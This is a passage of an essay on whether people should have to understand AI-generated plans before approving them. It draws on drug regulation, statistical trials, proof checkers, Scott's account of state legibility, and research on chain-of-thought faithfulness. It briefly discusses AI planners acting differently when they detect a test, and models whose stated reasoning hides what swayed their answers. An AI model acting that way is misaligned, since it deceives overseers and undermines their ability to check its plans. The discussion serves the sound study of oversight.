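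Teaching is usually much faster than discovery. An early version of AlphaZero learned as much from a small set of examples as it would have from at least 10,000 rounds of self-play training. But developers can replace a planner before its reviewers have caught up. Suppose each year's planner relies on ten new concepts and the reviewers can learn four of them. After five years they are 30 concepts behind. If the concepts are equally valuable and work independently, the reviewers miss 60% of the benefit of each year's advances. If four of the ten supply 90% of the benefit and the reviewers learn those four, they miss only 10%.

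A larger team could divide the concepts among its members and learn all ten, but only if the concepts can be understood separately.

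## Can trials or proofs take the place of understanding?

If the city's engineers can't learn why the relay table works, they could look for other reasons to trust it, such as a trial on the real grid or a mathematical proof. Neither can replace understanding under the strict comprehension requirement. A looser rule that allowed either one would sacrifice much less capability, and doctors have prescribed drugs under such a rule for decades.

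### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show that it works, but doesn't have to show how. The statute, published on govinfo as *New drugs*, requires full reports of the company's investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. Since 1962, companies have also needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which Congress defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, as quoted in the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). If a drug's mechanism is unknown, federal labelling rules require the label to state that.

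Doctors have used several familiar drugs for decades without agreeing on how they work. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. A mistaken theory about uric acid had led him to try it, and researchers still disagree about why it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846. Pharmacologists have identified many of the proteins these drugs act on, but they still don't agree on how the drugs cause unconsciousness. They also dispute how paracetamol relieves pain, although they know in detail how an overdose damages the liver.

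A hospital that applied the strict requirement in 1846 would have kept operating on conscious patients. But doctors now know much more about these drugs than the engineers know about their relay table. An anaesthetist can predict how a dose will affect a patient's breathing and blood pressure, notice when something is going wrong, and turn off the gas. She can do most of what the ladder of understanding requires without being able to say why the gas works. Doctors learned about these drugs from experience, including fatal poisonings. Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above the effective one, and several Americans died in 1949 after using it in place of table salt. Doctors now check the level of lithium in patients' blood.

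### When the explanation was wrong

Doctors can also harm patients by acting on a mechanism they wrongly think they understand. Heart attack survivors whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and they prescribed drugs that did suppress them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. The researchers first confirmed that a drug reduced a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers later stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, because 17 of 665 patients died in their first two weeks on it, compared with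 3 of 660 who didn't take it. Cardiologists now think that such drugs can set off fatal rhythms in damaged hearts by slowing the heart's electrical signals.

A doctor could hardly have noticed this from her own patients. Among 20 such patients, she could expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and neither number would have seemed unusual after a heart attack.

By the working definition, these doctors never understood the treatment, because they couldn't predict its most important side effect. But they had a coherent explanation, and they could see the extra beats disappear. A panel of cardiologists would probably have approved the plan. A prediction test might not have prevented that, because the examiners would have held the same mistaken belief. So reviewers who understand a plan, or think they do, still need trials where trials are possible.

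Thalidomide did its damage because of inadequate testing. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness, although the company had not established that it was safe in pregnancy. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in 1961, it had harmed an estimated 10,000 or more babies. Researchers did not identify the main protein involved until 2010, but tests on suitable pregnant animals could have given a warning without any knowledge of the mechanism. Trials on men with insomnia could not have revealed the danger, however large they were. The scandal helped to bring about the 1962 law.

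### Opaque tools and intellectual debt

In 2019, Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on the history of medicine to defend AI tools that nobody can explain. He argued that doctors' theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so insisting on an explanation may lead them to reject an accurate tool for a less accurate one. He wanted tools used only for purposes where evidence shows they are accurate and reliable. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly argued that existing methods of explaining AI decisions couldn't reassure a doctor about an individual patient, and that thorough testing was a better safeguard.

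Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, warned in 2019 that people build up an "intellectual debt" when they use answers and leave the explanations for later. One such debt may do little harm. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, about 70 years before John Vane explained its basic action. But the debts add up, because unexplained things may interact. Doctors know that aspirin and warfarin both hinder clotting, so they can predict that combining them will make bleeding more likely. If they had 20 drugs they couldn't explain, they would have to test 190 pairs to find out which ones interact.

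AI systems can build up this debt quickly because one system's output often changes the conditions another works under. Suppose one planner sets the city's relays and another sets its electricity prices, and each has passed its own trial. If low prices before a storm lead thousands of households to charge their cars, the lines may carry currents that never occurred in the relay trial.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues the opposite in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that people use satellite navigation without any expertise, though the engineers behind it do understand it. His stronger example is that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. They can do so because a theorem states exactly when it applies,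 which a successful trial doesn't. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to some people with otherwise healthy hearts, and they need some understanding of the drug to judge which patients differ enough from those in CAST to be given it.

### What a trial needs

CAST could produce an answer because many people have similar heart attacks. Random assignment made the two groups alike except for the drug and the effects of chance. The drug could harm only the patient who took it, and the researchers could stop the treatment when deaths rose. They had results within months. A trial of an AI system's plan needs similar conditions: many comparable cases, random assignment, limited and preferably reversible harm, and quick outcomes.

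The city could come close by installing the new relay settings in 20 districts chosen at random from 40 similar ones, each of which it can disconnect from the rest. Suppose the districts with the old settings have 60 blackouts in one season and those with the new settings have 40. If the settings made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. Blackouts tend to cluster, so the city would need more evidence than this calculation suggests, but it could probably confirm the benefit within a few seasons.

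Rare dangers take much longer to rule out. If a plan fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For small *p*, this is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Under the resulting rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The table applies this rule to a city with four severe storms a year.

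| Failure rate to rule out | Storms needed without a failure | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 75 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7,500 |

If one storm does go wrong, it would take about 47,000 storms to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Forty cities could pool their results and cut the 7,500 years to about 190, but only if the same settings suited all their grids.

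Self-driving cars offer far more cases. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Larger fleets can do it sooner, but developers may change the software every few weeks, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

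The rule also assumes that future cases will resemble the trials, and a planner might behave differently when it detects a test. Ordinary software, unlike a pill, can do this. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and clean up their exhaust during them. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

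### Which plans qualify?

Trials suit plans that are small and frequent, so the possible loss from requiring comprehension is easiest to avoid there.

| AI system's plan | Similar cases | Harm from a failure | Can a trial replace understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the city's bill reminders | Thousands a month | A late payment | Yes |
| Choosing which X-rays a radiologist reads first | Thousands a month | A delayed diagnosis | Mostly, if she still reads them all promptly |
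| Changing the relays in districts the city can disconnect | Dozens a year | A local blackout or a live fallen line | For the benefit, but not for rare dangers |
| Building the first plant of a new kind | None | Possibly a disaster | No |

A one-off plan provides at most one trial, and by the same calculation, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. If the plan is also irreversible, a failed trial causes the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Engineers can test parts of such a plan first, but they need to understand how the parts interact to know what the tests imply about the whole.

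Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, imagines an AI system designing a fusion power plant that produces a terawatt, as much as a thousand large nuclear reactors. The design relies on principles nobody has used before, so decades of experience with other plants offer no reassurance. Sahai would want communities of people to understand why the design works and what justifies confidence in its safety before anyone approves construction.

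Medicine faces a milder version of this problem with diseases so rare that a large trial is impossible. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on treatments tailored to individuals, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a company must identify a specific abnormality, connect it clearly to the disease and target it directly. The law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* notes that the legal standard stays the same, but one well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence may sometimes meet it.

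When there are too few patients for a statistical trial, the regulator gives more weight to understanding how a treatment works. CAST shows the risk, since its drugs also had a plausible mechanism. But correcting a genetic fault known to cause a disease is much more likely to help than suppressing extra heartbeats that are only associated with sudden death.

### What a proof checker certifies

A proof can cover every case, including storms that haven't happened yet. In 2026 AI systems proved many famous conjectures, and computers checked some of the proofs before any person understood them.

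One of these conjectures, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a 20-by-20 table, each combines about 2.4 billion billion products, but a shortcut gives the determinant in several thousand steps. In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent as tables grow. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that both show the number of steps needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

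Anthropic's 70-page paper came with about 73,000 lines of code for a proof checker called Lean, according to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. No mathematician had worked through the proof by then. A few days earlier, Anthropic's models had produced another proof that was 17.4 million lines long in Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. A person reading one line a second, eight hours a day, would need more than a year and a half to read it.

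Lean starts from a few basic assumptions and rules of inference, and a small core program checks that every step of a proof obeys them. People therefore have to trust the core program but not the AI system that wrote the proof. If the check succeeds, the final statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. People still have to check that the statement means what they intended.

A small detail in how a statement is written can change what its proof shows. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Suppose the city asks for a proof that the energy in the hospital's battery minus the energy the hospital needs is always at least zero, and writes both amounts as natural numbers. The statement is then true even if the battery is empty and the hospital needs 50 units, because 0 − 50 is also 0. Lean would correctly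 accept the proof, but the hospital could still lose power.

For a theorem such as VP ≠ VNP, specialists can check for this problem by reading the definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. They can then rely on the result without knowing why it is true. Proofs are an excellent substitute for understanding when the only question is whether an exact statement is true.

### Why plans are harder to specify

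Some software also has an exact purpose. A compiler, for example, translates a program into instructions for a computer, and the translation should behave as the original does. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 bugs by testing compilers with random programs. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations in the part of the CompCert compiler covered by a machine-checked proof, but they did find errors in parts the proof left out.

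A city has no such exact statement of what it wants from its grid, and a proof checker can't use "avoid harming anyone". Engineers could instead ask for a proof that power goes off within half a second of a line falling, but they would need a mathematical description of the grid. If that description is wrong about the inverters, as the simulator could be, the line may stay live even if the proof is correct. As Sahai puts it, "a theorem can only exist within a model", so people who rely on the guarantee need to understand the model and the evidence for it. davidad's proposal, in which people understand the world-model and software proves bounds on a policy, also depends on that understanding.

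Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding often can't tell what they need to know, so they are unlikely to ask the most useful question. If a city asks about the number of blackouts when it should have asked about their length, a proof checker can't catch the mistake.

Proofs can still reduce how much of a plan people have to understand. The engineers could ask for a proof that no combination of settings lets the planner disconnect the hospital. If they understand that limit and the model behind the proof, they can leave the thousands of individual settings to the computer. The working definition already lets people leave calculation to a computer.

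The same approach could help a team divide its work. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers let mathematicians split a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine the results. Similarly, a battery specialist could rely on a proved limit on what the relays do instead of trusting a colleague's word, though somebody still has to think of each limit worth proving.

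### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians have argued about what they lose when correct answers come faster than they can understand them. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the debate that began after OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. Terence Tao, who signed it, has the text on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

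The medallists accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that companies damage mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". After a person solves one, others normally spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students can learn it from a textbook. When companies rush out results, they leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed their statement within a week.

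The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but not with its order of priorities. Some mathematicians mainly want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps. Gowers belongs to the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

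In his response to the declaration, Nguyen adds that standards of understanding have changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. In a response that appears alongside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he argues that universities and journals have long rewarded mathematicians for output, so it would be strange to blame machines for producing it efficiently.

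Others think mathematicians can have both. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász argues for preserving people's ability to understand mathematics rather than preserving unsolved problems for them to work on. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) expects that human understanding can deepen even as producing mathematics depends on it less, though he fears that badly designed institutions could let human understanding stall. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematicians to interpret AI's results and universities to judge candidates more by talks and oral examinations, much as STOC now asks authors for videos.

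These critics all see some value in understanding, but they mostly disagree about whether it should come first and whether AI's results threaten it. Approving a plan raises a different problem, because people can take their time studying an unexplained theorem, but an unexplained change to the grid starts affecting them as soon as the city makes it.

Studying a proof can also take a lot of work. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes the day in October when OpenAI released 372 results, almost none of which any person had understood. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked an AI model what one central component achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper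 to answer.

Sahai proposes that research groups spend a term or a year studying each major set of ideas from AI, with help from AI systems. If understanding each of the 372 results took five people half a year, that one day's output would take 930 person-years. AI tools may speed up the work, but Sahai doubts they will remove the need for more people, because deep understanding takes time and each person's capacity is limited. He therefore wants a large reserve of mathematically trained people whom society can call on when it has to decide whether to build something like the fusion plant.

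## What did it cost when states imposed legibility on society?

Governments have often reorganised land and people so that officials could understand them from a desk, and some of these projects did terrible harm. James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, tried to explain why in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). His cases matter for the comprehension requirement because reviewers who have to understand every AI plan may come to favour the plan that is easiest to explain, even if another suits local conditions better.

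Scott uses "legibility" to mean how easily a state can see, count and control what it governs. Developers can make a model's answers more legible without changing how anyone lives. Early states could see very little. In the seventeenth century, the French crown knew so little about its subjects' property that no community paid more than a third of what it owed in the main land tax. To raise money for wars, the crown forced people to lend it money and lodged soldiers in their towns.

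States introduced permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers. Each record keeps only the few facts an official needs. Officials can then use the law to make society match the record. For example, if a land register has room for only one owner per field, villagers who used to share a field may lose their rights to it.

Scott argues that planners who impose legibility override metis, his Greek term for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. A farmer has metis if she knows which corner of her field floods first and changes what she plants there from year to year. Scott says every organisation relies on such knowledge, and he points to strikes in which employees nearly halt production just by following the official rules exactly.

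In Scott's view, a full-scale disaster requires four conditions:

1. **Administrative ordering.** Officials simplify nature or society so that they can record and manage it.
2. **High-modernist ideology.** Planners have so much faith in science and technology that they stop testing their ideas, and they tend to assume that whatever looks orderly will work well.
3. **Coercive power.** An authoritarian state is willing to force the design on people.
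4. **A weak civil society.** War, revolution or colonial rule has left people unable to resist.

Scott regards the administrative ordering of nature and society as an ordinary part of government. Even a high-modernist faith in scientific planning can lead to useful reforms where planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood. To measure the supply, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, then counted the nails they had left to work out how many trees there were of each size. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained. Foresters could then use tables of these results to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

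Foresters then made the forests easier to measure and manage. They cleared the underbrush and replaced mixed woodland, about three quarters of it broadleaved, with straight rows of conifers of the same age. Many of the new forests contained only Norway spruce or Scots pine.

The first crop took up to 80 years to mature, but it reversed the decline in the wood supply and earned so much that landowners saw little reason to bring back mixed forests. But peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines the old woodland had provided. After two or three generations of pure spruce, production had fallen by 20% to 30%, according to an estimate that Scott quotes. The first crop had been living off soil that the mixed forest had built up over centuries. By clearing dead wood and underbrush, foresters had removed much of what renewed that soil, including the insects and birds that lived there. Trees of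 a single species and age were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Foresters tried to repair the damage by putting up nest boxes and introducing ant colonies, which local schoolchildren looked after.

That estimate compares later spruce crops with the first one, so it doesn't show that spruce produced less wood than the mixed forest would have. If the mixed forest yields 100 units of wood in a given period and the first spruce crop yields 150, a 25% loss would leave later crops at about 112, which is still more than the mixed forest. Later crops would yield less than the mixed forest only if the first crop had exceeded it by less than a third. But this comparison counts only wood, as the foresters did, and leaves out what the peasants lost.

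Many foresters also started with woodland in poor condition. Kuester (2013), in *Contemporary research in forest history in Germany*, notes that conifers grow faster than broadleaved trees even on poor, over-exploited land. By the 1880s, some foresters were warning that single-species forests led to disease and exhausted soil.

Later measurements make the loss harder to see. Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues (2018), in *Wood density reduced while wood volume growth accelerated in Central European forests*, found from long-running experimental plots that forests have grown faster since 1870, although the wood has become less dense. They attribute the faster growth to warmer temperatures, longer growing seasons and other effects of climate change. A second spruce crop could therefore grow faster than the first even if damaged soil was slowing its growth.

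Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that Germany's spruce stocks fell by 17% between 2012 and 2022 but still totalled just over 1 billion cubic metres. It attributes the decline to climate change. Pine stocks rose over the same period, so planting a single species can't be the whole explanation.

The foresters could state their plan and give a reason for each step, but they couldn't predict its most important side effect, so by the working definition they didn't understand the plan. A trial wouldn't have helped much, because the first crop would have passed it. The German forests show the danger of trusting a plan because it looks simple, and of judging a plan by one number. The city could also judge an opaque plan by one number, if it scored its planner only on blackouts.

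### Tanzanian villages

When Tanzania became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to move into villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where he hoped they would farm together. His policy, called ujamaa (roughly "familyhood"), was voluntary at first, but in December 1973 he made village living compulsory.

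Mapolu, in *Tanzania*, quotes figures that show how fast the villages filled:

| Year | People in villages | Number of villages | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 531,000 | 1,956 | 271 |
| 1974 | 2.0 million | 5,628 | 360 |
| 1975 | 9.2 million | 6,384 | 1,433 |
| 1977 | over 13 million | 7,300 | 1,849 |

Scott estimates that at least 5 million people moved, while Mapolu puts the number at up to 9 million between 1973 and 1975. Fewer people moved than these totals suggest, because officials in some areas declared existing settlements to be planned villages. Police and militia forced many people from their homes, and officials burned houses so that they couldn't return.

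Officials often put the new villages beside main roads, where they could easily inspect them. About 60% of the villages were on semi-arid land unsuited to permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable fields. Agricultural advisers wanted single crops in straight rows, although many farmers had good reasons for growing several crops together. In a rehearsal for the national campaign, planners had a day to design each village. Some officials had a house taken down and rebuilt 50 feet away to make the lines neater.

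From 1973 to 1975, Tanzania needed huge food imports costing 1.2 billion shillings, which Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family. Scott blames the forced moves for a disastrous fall in production. In African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), Mahmood Mamdani calls the economic effect of compulsion "catastrophic".

However, the imports began in 1973, and the national order came only at the end of that year. Jones's *Food Security and Economic Development in Tanzania* points to harvest failures in 1973/74 and 1974/75, and to government prices so low that farmers had little reason to grow a surplus. Mapolu cites the economist Andrew Coulson's finding that rainfall records don't support drought as the cause of the shortages. That makes policy a more likely cause, but this could include the low prices as well as the national order.

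The evidence from export crops is similarly mixed. According to figures published by the United Nations University, cashew production grew by 7% a year from 1969 to 1974 and fell by 6.9% a year from 1976 to 1981. Coffee production went from shrinking by 3.1% a year to growing by 2.5%. The coffee figures fit Scott's account, because officials largely left the rich coffee-growing areas alone. But cotton and sisal production fell faster before the campaign than after it. Villagization probably made the food shortage worse, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

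The evidence against communal farming is clearer. Jones cites a survey of villages where communal plots took 20% of the labour and 8% of the land but produced less than 2% of the output. If the rest of the labour went into private plots, an hour of work there produced at least 12 times as much. Villagers prioritised their own plots, planting and weeding the communal ones late. *Agrarian Crisis and Economic Liberalisation in Tanzania* (1978) reports that attempts at collective production had ended by 1975.

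Tanzania's campaign was mild compared with Soviet collectivization. Stalin forced peasants onto large farms so that the state could seize their grain, and millions died in the famine of 1932–33. The collective farms grew wheat and other grains fairly well but were bad at producing fruit, vegetables and eggs, which mostly came from small private plots. Scott's explanation is that a crop like wheat tolerates rough treatment and simple routines, while one like raspberries needs constant attention from someone who knows the plants.

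In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, and the central government took grain based on these figures, which were easy to read but false. More than 30 million people starved, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*.

### What people gain from legibility

People can also suffer when a state lacks records about them. A health service without a register of births can't tell which children have missed a measles vaccine. If no record shows who owns a house, an insurer may refuse to pay for fire damage, and a court may be unable to stop someone from taking the house. Scott accepts that governments need simplified records to provide welfare and protect citizens' rights, and that controlling an epidemic requires experts to combine standard reports from hundreds of places, but he objects to planners who leave no room for local knowledge.

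Villagization also brought Tanzanians some benefits. Pambazuka News' *The village in Mwalimu Nyerere's thought* credits Nyerere's personal commitment with better health, education and water supplies in the villages.

In *State Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025) measured some of the campaign's lasting effects on attitudes. Because the campaign also brought a new school curriculum, they compared people who were of primary-school age at the time with people slightly too old or too young, then checked whether the difference was larger in districts where more people lived in planned villages. This separates the effect of the whole campaign from lasting differences between districts and from changes that affected everyone of a certain age.

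About two decades after the policy ended, people who had been at school under it identified more strongly with Tanzania than with their ethnic group. This preference increased by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra villagization in a district. Men were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to have married a woman from another ethnic group. But people exposed to the policy were more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to demand democratic accountability. Carlitz and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to what schools taught and find little effect from living in a village alone. Their study shows that a state can shape people's loyalties once it can reach them, but it doesn't measure harvests, so it can't confirm or refute Scott's account of the economic damage.

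Economists have questioned how original Scott's argument is. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, admires the book but sees it as the final stage of Austrian economists' long campaign against central planning. Friedrich Hayek, the best known of them, argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people and that market prices draw on it. Scott rejects Hayek's preference for markets because large companies also impose uniformity, although their simplifications have to make a profit.

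Jones explains the failure of ujamaa villages differently. In Jones's view, farmers were willing to cooperate, but the government didn't consult them, started with communal plots that competed with the farmers' own, and kept no proper records of who had done what work. If Jones is right, a simple plan might have worked with better incentives and the farmers' consent.

### Does the argument apply to AI plans?

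Requiring that humans understand an AI's plan simplifies the plan, whereas the German foresters and Tanzanian officials simplified what they governed. Reviewers can study a complicated plan for a complicated grid without changing the grid, but they could still come to favour uniform plans if they are short of time.

Suppose using one relay setting in all 40 of the city's districts would prevent $8 million of damage, while tailoring the settings to each district would prevent $10 million. The engineers already understand the common setting, but they need five hours to understand each district's tailored settings and have 100 hours. If the districts work independently and benefit equally, the engineers can approve tailored settings for 20 of them, and using the common setting in the rest allows $1 million of damage that tailored settings would have prevented. Another 100 hours of review would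 prevent that damage for perhaps $20,000 in wages, so the city should pay for more review before it settles for a simpler plan.

*Seeing Like a System* (2026) argues that institutions tend to favour simplified models over systems that respond to local conditions, because they want intelligent machines to be predictable and easy to audit. By this reasoning, the relay table, with its thousands of different settings, may be more like the old mixed forest than the rows of spruce, and the engineers who reject it may be repeating the foresters' mistake.

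But an AI planner simplifies too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, which draws mainly on the social scientist Herbert Simon but also cites Scott, describes AI models as compressed summaries that discard much of the detail in their data. Developers train them to do well on average, which can make them worse in rare situations and for small groups of people, and there may be no sign of this. If few of the simulated storms include a street where someone relies on a breathing machine, the planner may protect that street poorly, and nobody could find this out by reading several thousand unexplained settings.

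Scott's first condition, administrative ordering, would hold only in part, because requiring reviewers to understand a plan doesn't force anyone to reorganise society. But if the city rebuilt its grid to make later plans easier to follow, it would act much like the foresters who replanted forests to suit their tables.

When humans must fully understand a plan, reviewers may still trust it too much because it looks tidy, though prediction tests offer some protection against that. Without this requirement, officials may trust a simulator's score too much. In *The slovenly wilderness*, Horning applies Scott's argument about metis to AI companies, which he thinks want customers to believe that their systems can replace people's local knowledge. A city that believed this might dismiss its experienced line workers and then have nobody who could notice the planner's mistakes.

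The third condition, coercive power, depends on who carries out the plan. The requirement gives reviewers only the power to refuse a plan. A city has far less power over its residents than Stalin had over his subjects, but the residents can't easily switch to another grid. An authoritarian government could also impose a plan that its reviewers understood perfectly.

The requirement could help most with the fourth condition, because people can organise against a plan more easily when someone can explain what it will do to them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay describes how grain merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades. The owners of grain elevators bought wheat from farmers, then mixed good and poor wheat so that the blend just qualified for a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise because the system seemed technical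 and its unfairness was hard to explain. Residents who suffered more blackouts under the relay table would have the same problem.

People need the power to reject a plan as well as the ability to understand it. In the 1960s, 15 villages in southern Tanzania had already set up the kind of voluntary communal farming that President Nyerere wanted. When the government ordered every family there to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers knew it would take a lot of work and earn them nothing, so they protested through their association. The ruling party banned the association and seized its assets.

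The people who understand a plan may also lack the local knowledge to judge it. Tanzania's agricultural experts could explain why they wanted single crops in straight rows, but the farmers knew the soil. A panel of engineers might approve a storm plan without knowing that one switch freezes every January. The city should include line workers among its reviewers and take their objections seriously, even when the workers can't fully explain them. The comprehension requirement allows this, because reviewers have to understand a plan to approve it but not to reject it.

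## Can the requirement be enforced?

An inspector checking whether the city follows the comprehension requirement can read what the planner gives the city's engineers, but she cannot directly observe whether they understand it. This material may include the plan, an explanation of it and the chain of thought that led to it. A rule could set standards for each of these texts, but a planner can meet them and still leave the engineers unable to predict what the plan will do.

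### The plan as written

A rule about the plan might require plain language, a complete list of actions and contingencies, and a maximum length. Inspectors can easily check all of these. Software can also compare each command the planner sends during a storm with the approved plan and block any that the plan doesn't contain.

The relay table could still pass, except perhaps on length. A length limit could even make plans worse, because the planner could replace several thousand settings with "adjust the relays to keep blackouts short", which anyone can read but leaves every decision to the planner. The city could ban open-ended instructions, but many plans need some, so somebody would have to judge how much freedom to allow the planner.

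### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

The city could also require the planner to explain each step. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it is what actually led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test for this. Researchers add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

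Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to that answer, and in 69.7% of these its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it varied with the kind of hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
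|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The figures depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Classifying the same chains of thought a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

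By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress this information in their answers, but the instructions required only a choice of answer, so many models may have left the hint out just to be brief. A planner that has to give its reasons might disclose more.

Unfaithful reasoning seems rarer when nobody adds a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. This test detects unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to contradictory answers, so the true rates are probably higher.

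More capable models may explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models more often identify the evidence behind their own decisions. But one prompting method made their explanations more humanlike and less faithful.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checks explanations of model behavior by experiment. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from a model called Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the names had caused it. The researchers then had AI agents predict the results of many such experiments. Some agents could use one of three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none of the tools improved their predictions.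 Requiring reviewers to inspect the planner's internal workings might therefore add little for now.

Each of these investigations costs only a dollar or two in computing, so the city could afford to test many of the planner's reasons. A rule that explanations must pass such experiments is easier to enforce than a rule that they must be honest. An explanation that fails may still help reviewers understand the plan, as long as what it says about the grid is true.

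### Rewarding the appearance of readable reasoning

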